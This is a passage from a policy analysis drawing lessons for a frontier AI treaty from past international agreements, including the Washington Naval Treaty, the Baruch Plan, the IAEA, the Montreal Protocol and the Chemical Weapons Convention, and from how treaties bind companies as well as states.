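Trade is a crude test because it depends on much besides a secretariat. Some organisations may therefore be classed as living or as zombies for reasons unrelated to their own work. All 70 were also trying to promote free trade, which is very different from restraining a dangerous technology. Gray acknowledges that an organisation can fail at its original task and succeed at another. The Economic Community of West African States did little for trade but later built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

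She attributes much of the difference to the staff. An organisation does better if it can attract able people and its members let them make decisions. The Caribbean Community put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, to honour the country's prime minister. Guyana was fairly prosperous at the time, but the city later became poor and violent, and the secretariat struggled to fill its senior posts. An AI oversight body could have trouble recruiting from the start, because the companies it inspected would want to hire the same people.

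Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2020), in *Death of international organizations*, finds that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 no longer exist. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, in *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, report that some withdrawals hasten an organisation's death, whereas the exit of a region's dominant power can lead to reform or bring countries back. The possibility of reform or return is less reassuring for an agreement on frontier AI, because if the United States or China left, the other would have little reason to keep holding back while it waited for reforms.

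Governments can also point to a dormant organisation as evidence that they are dealing with a problem. In a brief for the United Nations University, Gray recommends comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, which would help distinguish a temporary lull from a lasting decline.

### Good compliance with modest promises

States mostly obey the treaties they sign, even if the treaties often achieve little. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued that when a state falls short, the cause is usually an ambiguous treaty, a lack of capacity, or social and economic changes outside the state's control, rather than deliberate cheating. They therefore saw little use for punishment, which is expensive, easier to impose on weak states than on strong ones, and likely to start a long exchange of retaliation. They preferred to settle disputes by discussion, give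 struggling states money and technical help, and make every state's conduct visible. A state that expects others to discover a violation quickly has less to gain from one, even if nobody would punish it.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but deny that this makes enforcement unnecessary. In their analogy, a school board member whose district has cut its orchestras' rehearsals by 75% finds that they make no more mistakes in concert than orchestras in a neighbouring district that made no cuts. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but her orchestras may have coped by playing easier music. States can likewise choose easier commitments, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break.

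Comparing treaties requires a measure of how difficult they are to keep. Downs and colleagues use depth, meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their example, two countries charge tariffs of 100% and consider cutting them. If one cheats, the other retaliates by raising its own tariffs again for a set number of periods. Two periods of retaliation are enough to sustain a 5% cut. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

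US–Soviet arms control during the Cold War mostly fits this account. The interim agreement of 1972 froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The next agreement, SALT II, would have let nuclear weapons increase by 50–70% by 1985. But the INF Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of missiles, and the START treaty of 1991 cut warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues are unsure how much these later treaties changed what the two sides would have done anyway, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons soon disappeared. There is less reason for doubt about the INF Treaty, which the two sides signed almost two years before the Berlin Wall fell.

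In trade, enforcement grew stronger as the commitments became more demanding. Under GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and the members authorised sanctions only once. When they agreed to much lower barriers in the 1990s, they replaced GATT with the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rulings took effect unless every member rejected them. A large member can still undermine such a system. Since 2019 the WTO's appeals court has been unable to hear cases because the United States has blocked the appointment of new judges.

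The history of oil tanker regulation suggests that inspection and penalties work best together. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit. The 1978 rules instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Inspectors could check for the tanks in port, and the authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, at a cost to its operator of about $20,000 a day. Almost all tankers then complied, even though the tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space. The equivalent for AI would be a rule about equipment that an inspector could see, backed by the power to withhold something a developer needs.

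Some breaches don't fit the explanations that Chayes and Chayes offered. Downs and colleagues point out that almost nobody attributed the European Community's subsidies for wheat flour and pasta to confusion over the trade rules. Breaches of the 1999 Gothenburg Protocol, which limits air pollution, don't fit either. Its wording was clear, the parties had enough time to meet their obligations, and governments with greater political capacity complied no better than others.

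Leaders may also prefer weak penalties. According to Downs and colleagues, politicians know that a powerful industry may one day press them to break trade rules, so they set penalties high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough that they can cheat when they need to. A government that thinks it might want to race in five years would have a similar reason to keep an AI body's penalties low.

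They concede that new technology, changing prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. But they complain that diplomats know little about how to bring about such changes and more about how to use penalties.

An AI treaty that stopped the leading developers from building their next systems would be very deep, so we can learn little about it from the high compliance rates of ordinary treaties. Some breaches would still happen for the reasons Chayes and Chayes give. A government might not know what a company on its territory was training, and two governments could honestly disagree about whether improving an existing model counted as building a new one.

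### Battleships and domestic politics

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required more of its members than most arms agreements. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to hold their battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3, scrap many ships, and build almost no new battleships for ten years.

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, Leicht points out that the naval race continued after the First World War despite its cost. It ended only when Britain could no longer afford it and the Americans had little need for more naval power, though the case for stopping had been just as good for several years. He concludes that even a well-designed AI proposal will achieve nothing until events change what governments want, and that advocates should prepare short, narrow measures that leaders could adopt in a crisis.

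A single case can illustrate this claim but is weak evidence for it. The financial pressure behind the naval treaty is also weaker for AI. Taxpayers paid for battleships, which earned nothing, while private investors pay for much of frontier AI development and expect a return. That could change if returns disappoint them. Leicht, writing in 2025, also thought that no major AI power had a reason to offer terms the others could accept, and that governments disagreed about how much AI mattered. He warned that a government that changed its mind during negotiations might discard what its officials had already agreed.

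The naval treaty also shows that states break deep agreements on purpose. Downs and colleagues report that Japan built the cruiser *Atago* 20% larger than it announced, and that Italy did much the same with one of its own ships. The United States missed most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to the ones it knew about. The Americans were not entirely innocent. Two of their aircraft carriers weighed nearly 36,000 tons, against a limit of 33,000, which they justified with a clause that allowed extra weight for protection against air and submarine attack. Chayes and Chayes might call that ambiguity. (Downs and colleagues also mention the giant battleship *Yamato*, but Japan began building it in 1937, after it had left the treaty.)

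Competition also moved to cruisers, because the treaty limited their size but not their number. The navies built more of them until a further agreement in 1930. An AI agreement that capped only the computation used in training might similarly lead developers to spend more on better algorithms.

### The Baruch Plan and the question of who goes first

In early 1946 only the United States had the atomic bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from diverting civilian nuclear plants to military use. It proposed an international authority that would own or manage the most dangerous activities. If a country seized one of the authority's plants, the others would have an unmistakable warning and some time to react.

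President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch kept the authority but added punishment because, he said in his speech (reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*, 1946), terror had never stopped people from using a weapon. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message from Australia's foreign minister, quotes Baruch's list of offences, which ranged from possessing a bomb to running a dangerous project without a licence. Under the UN Charter, any of the Security Council's five permanent members could veto the punishment of a state, so Baruch wanted to remove the veto for atomic offences. The delegates received the speech warmly, but according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, many privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

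A few days later, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a different treaty. Smith (1946), the US ambassador in Moscow, reported that it would have banned atomic weapons and required existing stocks to be destroyed.

The two plans required different countries to take the first risk. Under Baruch's, the United States would have kept its bombs until the whole control system was working. The Soviet Union would meanwhile have had to reveal its nuclear resources, give up its own bomb project, and accept an authority in which America's friends had most of the votes. Under Gromyko's, the Americans would have destroyed their bombs in return for a promise they had no good way to check. Delegates were still making that objection more than three years later, according to United Nations records. In terms of the payoff tables, each side was asking the other to hold back alone for a while.

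On 30 December 1946 the commission adopted the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The wide support made little difference, because the report went next to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union later accepted that the ban and the controls could start at the same time, but the two sides never agreed on the controls themselves. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

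A better sequence might not have saved the plan, because a state determined to catch up has no reason to accept a treaty that keeps it behind. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable.

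The same conflict exists over AI. The leader would like to inspect its rivals before it slows down, and the rivals would like the leader to slow down before they admit inspectors. But the United States doesn't have the monopoly on AI that it had on the bomb. China already has capable developers, so both sides have something to give up and could take small steps at the same time. The veto is as hard to avoid as it was in 1946. The draft treaty on superintelligence described at the beginning lets any council member veto the rules, so it has the weakness that Baruch tried to remove.

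### A smaller bargain for the nuclear agency

By the end of 1953 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had all tested nuclear weapons, and it was too late to prevent an arms race. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, President Eisenhower proposed a plan that would not require any country to disarm or surrender a veto. The nuclear powers would hand over some of their uranium to an international agency, which would distribute it for electricity, medicine and agriculture.

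The United States hoped to win goodwill and keep some influence over a technology that was going to spread anyway. Countries without nuclear industries wanted reactors, fuel and training. In return, they would accept inspections of whatever they received through the agency.

The Soviet Union at first wanted a promise that nobody would use nuclear weapons. Molotov also objected, reasonably, to Dulles, the US secretary of state, that civilian reactors would produce material for bombs. The Americans said they would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary, and it eventually joined the negotiations. The threat of exclusion was believable because the agency could supply reactors without Moscow's participation, whereas an agency meant to stop an arms race would have needed it.

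India led the resistance to strict inspections. It argued that they would fall on poor countries that needed help, while states with bombs and their own uranium would escape them. The founders settled on a statute that let the agency inspect only projects it assisted or those the countries concerned asked it to inspect.

The resulting agency, the IAEA, came into being in July 1957. Its statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including those of at least three of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. The agency therefore couldn't begin without the support of major nuclear countries, but none of the five could block it alone.

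At first the International Atomic Energy Agency could do very little. Eisenhower's uranium bank was little used, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to deal directly with their customers. The agency could not enter a country that had not invited it, and it had no authority over anyone's weapons. Its first general inspection rules, in 1961, covered only fairly small reactors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency got most of its authority after it was founded, from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. In return, they got access to civilian technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. The five countries that had already tested a weapon could keep theirs. West German and Japanese companies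 feared that inspectors would expose their commercial secrets while their American competitors escaped inspection. To reassure them, the United States offered to open its own civilian plants to inspectors.

Until the 1990s, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mostly checked the material that governments had declared. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its Tuwaitha nuclear centre. After the Gulf War of 1991, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which each state can choose whether to accept. It gives inspectors more information, faster access to undeclared locations, and the right to test the surroundings for traces of nuclear material.

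The agency still can't punish a serious violation itself. It reports the matter to the Security Council, where the permanent members have the veto that Baruch wanted to abolish. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

It helped the IAEA that the leading nuclear powers had something to offer other countries in return for inspections. The leaders in AI do too, such as chips or access to advanced models. But the most important feature of the bargain doesn't carry over. The IAEA tries to stop additional countries from getting the bomb, and it left the leading countries alone. The American and Soviet arsenals grew enormously after 1957. An oversight body that restrained the leading AI developers would have to bind the leaders as well, which Baruch's plan attempted and Eisenhower's did not.

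Nuclear inspectors look for materials that are scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. Someone who obtains a trained AI model can copy it in minutes, so AI inspectors would have to rely more on checking the chips and data centres that developers need to build one. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took 40 years, and a serious failure in Iraq, to get from its statute to the stronger inspection powers of the Additional Protocol. If dangerous AI systems arrive within a few years, a body that starts out as weak as the early IAEA won't have time to improve in the same way.

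### How the ozone treaty attracted outsiders

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. CFCs damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Unlike the IAEA, the Protocol limited what the leading producers themselves could do.

CFC producers had resisted regulation for years. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but DuPont, the world's largest producer, argued that the evidence did not justify going further. In 1986, DuPont and the rest of the American industry came out in favour of international limits. They expected tighter American rules anyway and did not want to face them while their European rivals carried on as before. DuPont was also well placed to sell substitutes. In March 1988, after a scientific review had strengthened the evidence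 against CFCs, it announced that it would stop making them.

The original Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. It would take effect only after at least 11 parties, together accounting for at least two thirds of the world's consumption in 1986, had ratified it. That threshold was practically out of reach without the United States and most of the European Community, so parties that ratified early could be confident that their largest competitors would face the same limits. The Protocol came into force on schedule at the beginning of 1989.

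The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out by restricting their trade with members. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year, and later stopped exporting to them and restricted trade in products that contained CFCs. A country that expected most of its trading partners to join could therefore expect to lose both suppliers and customers if it did not. Countries that had not ratified were exempt if they could show that they were keeping to the treaty's limits. As Barrett argued, members had good reason to enforce the restrictions, because otherwise production would have moved to non-members.

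The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals gave poorer countries that consumed little of them an extra ten years to comply, but China and India still stayed out. They saw no reason to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members agreed to set up a fund to cover the additional costs of switching to substitutes. It had $160 million for its first three years and would receive another $80 million if China and India joined. China did so in 1991 and India in 1992. They had some bargaining power because their growing use of CFCs could have cancelled out much of what the others had achieved.

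*Lessons for COP30*, an article by the environmental news site Earth.Org, credits the Protocol with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. That figure doesn't show how much of the reduction would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues doubted that the treaty required countries to do more than they would have done anyway. They noted that most of the cuts came before ratification, and quoted the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, who thought it merely recorded reductions that countries were prepared to make voluntarily. This criticism is strongest for the original target of a 50% cut. The members later replaced that target with a complete phase-out and brought in countries whose consumption was rising. It is much less likely that all of them would have gone so far without the trade restrictions or the fund.

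Some of these conditions exist for AI. A few countries control most of the supply of advanced chips, so they could withhold chips from those outside a treaty. There are few frontier developers, and some may prefer a common rule to one that binds them alone. A treaty could require its parties to hold a set share of the world's AI computing power before it comes into force. This would resemble the two-thirds rule and prevent the treaty from taking effect with only minor participants.

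The chemical companies, however, could replace CFCs with other products, and CFCs were a small part of DuPont's business. OpenAI and Anthropic exist to build advanced AI, and neither has a substitute to sell if an agreement forbids its next model. Governments also had no military reason to want more CFCs than their rivals had.

Cheating on the ozone treaty can be detected from outside the country responsible, without inspectors. In 2018 scientists reported that the atmosphere contained more of one banned CFC than official figures could explain, and later measurements traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. An AI oversight body could not detect training runs this way, because training a model leaves no such trace in the air.

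### Learning from failures as well as successes

The nuclear agency and the ozone treaty come up often in discussions of AI partly because they survived. Suppose that negotiators write 100 treaties, that 80 of them require ratification by particular powerful states, and that a quarter succeed whether or not they have this requirement. Of the 25 successful treaties, 20 will have it. Someone who studied only the successes would find the requirement in 80% of them and might conclude that it caused their success.

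The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot come into force until 44 named states ratify it, and this requirement has done harm. After 30 years, several of those states, including the United States and China, still haven't ratified. The IAEA's statute required ratification by any three of five named countries, and the ozone treaty required it from countries that together accounted for a set share of consumption. Both rules ensured that important countries took part without giving each of them a veto. An AI treaty may have to name the United States and China anyway, but each additional country it named could also block it.

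Negotiations that never began are even harder to study. Fearon warned that governments bargain seriously mainly where they already expect to be able to enforce the result, and this applies to the ozone talks and the IAEA. The political scientist Beth Simmons finds that nearly all research on treaty effects has selection problems, because states write treaties for particular purposes and then choose whether to ratify them. The statistical studies include more failures than a list of famous cases does, but they can't include treaties that governments thought too hopeless to attempt.

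Sceptics also select their examples. Downs and colleagues acknowledge that their cases of cheating are counterexamples, not a typical sample. The Baruch Plan is famous partly because it failed just before a dangerous arms race, and a plan that failed without consequences would have been forgotten.

Old successes may also have depended on political conditions that have since changed. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review, covers 35 organisations that writers on AI commonly use as models and 24 that they rarely mention. It warns that proposals based on decades-old organisations often overlook how governments now behave. States increasingly extend or adapt existing institutions, and the United States has moved away from treaties towards non-binding agreements. Eisenhower proposed a new agency when American foreign policy favoured building them. A president who wanted to do the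 same for AI would have to persuade a more reluctant Senate, or settle for an agreement that the next president could abandon.

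## How companies differ from states in being bound

A treaty on frontier AI would bind governments, but companies do most of the work it would have to restrain. According to Just Security, Stanford's AI Index counted dozens of significant machine-learning models for 2022, and industry released all but three of them. In one way a company is much easier to bind than a state, because it is subject to courts that can fine it, search its premises and jail its managers. But those courts belong to a state, and they can enforce a treaty against a company only if that state has turned the treaty into law and wants the law obeyed.

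### How a treaty reaches a company

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, binds companies in the usual way, through national law. It forbids its member states to make chemical weapons, and Article VII requires each of them to prohibit "natural and legal persons" (people, and organisations such as companies) on its territory from doing anything the treaty forbids the state to do (text reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site). The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, accepts either criminal or administrative penalties for this purpose. Under an OPCW checklist for legislators, national law must also require companies to report the information inspectors need.

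A company that ignores these rules breaks the law of the country it operates in. The inspectors raise the matter with the government, which then deals with the company. The government can use a statute that bans an activity, a licence with conditions, a contract that attaches conditions to public money, or criminal charges against managers.

In Britain, companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must supply information and admit international inspectors, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). Anyone who wants to make or keep the most dangerous chemicals also needs a licence, and 11 organisations received one in 2025. An AI law could similarly require developers to declare their large data centres every year and get a licence before a very large training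 run.

Putting a treaty into national law takes time. Congress passed the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998, almost eighteen months after the treaty took effect. A six-month delay in an AI race might matter more than that delay did for chemical plants.

The European Commission can fine companies directly, but it relies on national authorities to collect the money, and EU members spent decades building a common legal system before companies took such fines for granted. A new AI body would have no comparable legal system. Just Security adds that international organisations are poorly suited to direct participation by companies and often strongly oppose it, so developers might have no seat in the body that wrote their rules.

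### Why a company might defect where a state would not

A state has to consent to a treaty, but a legislature can bind a company that objects. Within one country, this solves the participation problem that much of the theory and many of the experiments address. But the company can still lobby against the law, and a government will listen carefully if it thinks its security depends on that company and only one or two others.

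States and companies also leave in different ways. A member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw by giving 90 days' notice, so the other members know it is leaving. A company can't resign from a statute, but it can relocate, work through a foreign subsidiary, or sell its models and transfer its staff to a buyer the law doesn't cover. Article VII of the convention requires members to punish their own citizens, but not their companies, for forbidden acts abroad. If an AI treaty copied that wording, it would not oblige the United States to stop an American company from training a forbidden model in a country outside the treaty.

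A frontier developer would still find it hard to relocate, because it needs enormous amounts of electricity and chips whose export a few governments control. But it could easily move a finished model, since the weights fit on a handful of hard drives.

A struggling company also has a shorter time horizon than most governments. In the repeated game described earlier, two states with a discount factor of 0.9 could sustain an agreement even if cheating went unanswered for up to six rounds. Suppose that each of two developers has a 30% chance per round of running out of money or being taken over, after which it no longer cares about the agreement. Their effective discount factor falls to 0.63, and they can sustain the agreement only if cheating goes unanswered for no more than one round. Google can be far more patient than a start-up that must raise money next year. An elected government may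 be impatient too, but the country it governs continues to exist after an election.

Investors can make voluntary restraint harder. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, lists antitrust law, directors' fiduciary duties, trade secrets and private lawsuits among the legal risks for AI companies that agree to slow down together. American courts usually defer to directors' business judgement, so a shareholder who sued over a cautious decision would probably lose. Investors can put more pressure on directors by refusing to finance the next model. A binding law helps directors resist, because investors can't properly demand that they break it or get a better offer from a domestic rival under the same limits.

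Courts can also make companies pay for harm, whereas foreign states are usually immune. But liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company can lose only what it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is $5 billion. A precaution that halved the risk at a cost of $20 billion would save the public $50 billion but the company only $2.5 billion, so the company would not pay for it unless a regulator made it do so.

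Some secrets are harder for companies to keep than for governments. A company's employees can join a competitor and take much of what they know with them, while a government can classify a project and imprison people who talk about it. Cheating is therefore easier to discover when the developer is a private company than when it is a state.

Departing staff can punish a company for restraint as well as expose its cheating. If a laboratory slows down alone, researchers who want to build the most capable systems can move to a competitor. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. A board that tried to obey an unpopular limit might face the same reaction, although that dispute was not about a treaty. A law that covered every laboratory in the country would leave unhappy researchers fewer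 places to go.

Most of these comparisons suggest that a company is easier to restrain than a state, provided its government wants to restrain it. A government that wants its own developer to win may pass a weak law, decline to investigate, or give the developer public contracts. It may even push a reluctant company to proceed. The Defense Production Act, for example, lets the US president require companies to put government orders first. In that case the developer's legal duty to its government conflicts with the government's duty under the treaty, and the courts in the company's home country are no help to other countries.

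### State laboratories, and models that nobody can recall

Domestic penalties mean very little if the developer is a state laboratory, because a government that fined it would be moving money between its own accounts. Other states would have to rely on inspections and their ability to retaliate.

Under international law, a state is generally responsible for what its agencies do and for what private parties do on its instructions or under its control. It is usually responsible for an independent company's actions only if it failed to take steps the law required. A government that wanted to race while denying it would therefore do better to leave the work to a nominally private firm. Treaty drafters can reduce this advantage by obliging each state to prevent forbidden development by anyone on its territory.

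Many developers fall between these types. A private company may depend on military contracts, and a Chinese company may have private shareholders but little power to refuse Beijing. Just Security recounts how China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2023 cut their value by trillions of dollars and split Alibaba into six. A government with that much power over its companies could enforce an AI treaty quickly, but it could also direct them to break one.

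Some violations cannot be undone, no matter who owns the developer. A court can halt a training run or order a company to delete a model. But if the company has published the weights, anyone may have copied them, and deleting the original does not remove the copies. The people who downloaded the model can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. They still need chips to run it, so chip controls would keep some of their value, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

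A developer that raced in secret can in principle return to restraint, but retaliation cannot undo the publication of a model's weights, which gives a capability to people who never joined the agreement. The threat of a fine may also do little to deter a developer that is about to go bankrupt. An oversight body would therefore want governments to require permission before publication and to control what happens to the weights when a company fails or changes owners.

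### International inspectors in private chemical plants

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, officials from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspect private businesses, including American ones. Under Title 22 of the U.S. Code, the government first asks the owner for consent, which the owner may refuse "for any reason or no reason". If the owner refuses, the government can ask a judge for a warrant. For a routine inspection, the judge must promptly grant one if the government shows, among other things, that the plant is subject to inspection and that the OPCW chose it by the proper procedure. Wilfully obstructing an authorised inspection is illegal.

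Another member of the treaty may request a challenge inspection if it suspects a violation. If the owner of an American site refuses, the US government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. That is a much higher standard, and a foreign government might have to reveal its intelligence to meet it.

Congress added other protections for business. Unless the treaty requires it, inspectors may not examine research, pricing or personnel data. Samples may not leave the United States for analysis. These limits would make AI inspections difficult, because inspectors would often need to look at a company's research to learn what it was training.

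The president can also refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The Convention itself gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection, so Congress gave the American government a power to refuse that it didn't give companies.

American chemical manufacturers supported ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The treaty restricts trade in listed chemicals with non-members, so they stood to lose export sales if the United States stayed out. Most of them had no wish to make chemical weapons, and the treaty required little of them beyond some paperwork and an occasional inspection. By contrast, a treaty that limited frontier models would restrict an AI developer's main product.

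OPCW (2025) reports the number of inspections carried out under the treaty in 2024 at each type of industrial site. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous chemicals and Schedule 3 those with the widest industrial uses. The last row covers plants that make other organic chemicals.

| Type of site | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 42 | 18% |
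| Schedule 3 | 374 | 10 | 3% |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,441 | 137 | 3% |

The inspectors recorded no "uncertainties" about compliance at any of the 200 sites. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Three other visits were to plants that turned out not to be open to inspection, because their declarations contained mistakes. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero reports that inspectors visited three industrial sites in Britain in 2025 and left no issue unresolved.

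These results are consistent with widespread compliance, but infrequent inspections could also explain them. If the OPCW chose plants in the last row at random each year, any given plant would have a 73% chance of going ten years without a visit. Industrial inspections fell from 241 a year in 2015–2019 to about 80 in 2020 and 2021, and had not fully recovered by 2024. Inspectors took samples at only six industrial sites that year. Nobody requested a challenge inspection of a suspected site.

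In declarations for 2023, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that the exporting and importing countries' figures disagreed for 567 of the 807 international transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the reporting threshold. Most of these discrepancies are presumably errors or differences in accounting. An AI treaty that tracked chips by comparing exporters' and importers' records would need those records to match far more often.

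The worst known violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention was a state, Syria. It joined in 2013 and declared its chemical weapons, but the OPCW was still trying to establish the full extent of the country's programme when the regime fell in December 2024. Companies have given the OPCW much less trouble, perhaps because they had so little to gain from breaking the rules.

There are far fewer frontier data centres than chemical plants, so an AI inspectorate would have the considerable advantage of being able to visit every site often.

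### Seabed miners with two possible regulators

An international body can also contract with companies directly. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. To mine there, a private company needs a contract with the Authority and the sponsorship of a member state.

Mondaq's *Deepsea Mining Companies Bring Landmark Claims Against The International Seabed Authority* describes two such contractors, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining. Nauru sponsors the first and Tonga the second, but both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. They obtained contracts in 2011 and 2012 to explore about 75,000 square kilometres each. Each sponsor is responsible for ensuring that its company obeys international law. In 2011 the Law of the Sea tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber advised that a sponsor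 must take reasonable legal and administrative steps to secure compliance, but need not guarantee it.

The Authority can fine a contractor, or suspend or end its contract, for serious violations. Except in an emergency, it must first give the contractor a chance to go to court. This gives the Authority more power over private companies than most international organisations have.

But the United States never joined the Convention, and a 1980 American law lets the government license American companies to mine the same seabed. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up licensing. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied under new rules in January 2026 for an area of 65,000 square kilometres. Part of that area overlaps areas its sister companies hold under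 contract with the Authority. The corporate group was therefore keeping its contracts under the international system while asking a state outside that system for permission to mine.

The Authority began an inquiry into whether contractors had broken their obligations. The group's American application largely prompted it, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). Terra Daily's *Deep-sea mining firm TMC sues international regulator* reported that in June the Nauru-sponsored company went to the tribunal to stop the Authority from cancelling its contract, which was due for renewal in July. The Tongan-sponsored company brought a similar claim.

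On 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to tell the companies what the inquiry was about and let them respond. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026) notes that the chamber had never heard a dispute of this kind before. The parent company, TMC (2026), welcomed the orders as a victory for the rule of law. They were interim orders about fair procedure, and the chamber did not decide whether the companies had broken their contracts.

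The American application meanwhile went ahead. On 9 November the company said it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Approval would be a change, because as of early 2026 the responsible agency had granted exploration licences but never a commercial mining permit, as Mondaq's *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations* notes.

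American courts might still obstruct the mining. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) describes a suit that conservation groups filed in September over the agency's certification of the application. The groups alleged that the agency broke American law by withholding documents from the public. They did not ask the court to enforce the international system, which the United States has not accepted. Legal 500 warns that companies mining under American permits also face legal risks in other countries.

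The Authority helped provoke this. It has been drafting the rules for commercial mining since 2014 and has not finished them, so its contractors have spent heavily without knowing the terms on which they could mine. An AI body that made developers wait years for its rules would give them a similar grievance.

If such a body used contracts, it would have to bind the whole corporate group and any later owner of a model, not just the subsidiary that signed. It would also owe developers a fair hearing, which is a reasonable protection. But it would need emergency powers, because a developer could publish a model before the first hearing, whereas minerals can stay on the seabed while a mining dispute waits for a judge. If the United States refused to join, American developers might never need a contract.

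### A contract between clothing brands and unions

In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within weeks, clothing brands and trade unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a private contract that eventually covered more than 200 companies and about 1,600 factories.

Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. Each brand had to make its suppliers carry out the repairs, help ensure that the suppliers could afford them, and stop buying from any that refused. Although the factory owners did not sign the Accord, they complied because they would otherwise lose many of their foreign customers at once.

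The brands also faced a penalty. A committee with equal numbers of brand and union representatives heard complaints, and either side could then go to binding arbitration. Under a 1958 treaty, courts in most countries enforce arbitration awards, so a union could enforce an award against a brand in its home country without waiting for the government there to act. In 2016 the unions brought cases against two brands for failing to make suppliers fix hazards on time. Both settled, one for $2.3 million.

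By the time the first agreement ended in 2018, factories had corrected about 85% of the hazards the engineers originally found, though often long after the deadline. It is hard to say how much the arbitration clause contributed. Walmart and Gap refused to sign, citing legal liability among their reasons, and joined a rival scheme with weaker obligations towards workers' representatives. That scheme reported a repair rate of over 90% by the end of 2018. Each scheme measured its own progress, and they covered mostly different factories, so the figures don't prove that the weaker agreement was as good. But both schemes could cut off factories that failed to make repairs, which may have mattered more than the possibility of arbitration.

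The Accord also needed the host country's tolerance. Factory owners and Bangladeshi officials wanted local control, a court case threatened to close the Accord's office in Dhaka, and in 2020 a new council that included the factory owners took over its work there.

Chip makers, cloud companies and large customers could sign a comparable contract, promising not to deal with any AI developer that refused inspection. They would have less power over developers than the brands had over factories, because a brand could choose among thousands of factories, while a business that wants the best AI model has only a few suppliers. Some of the largest cloud companies also build frontier models or own shares in companies that do, so they would have to enforce the contract against themselves or their own investments.

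### Chemical makers and reactor operators

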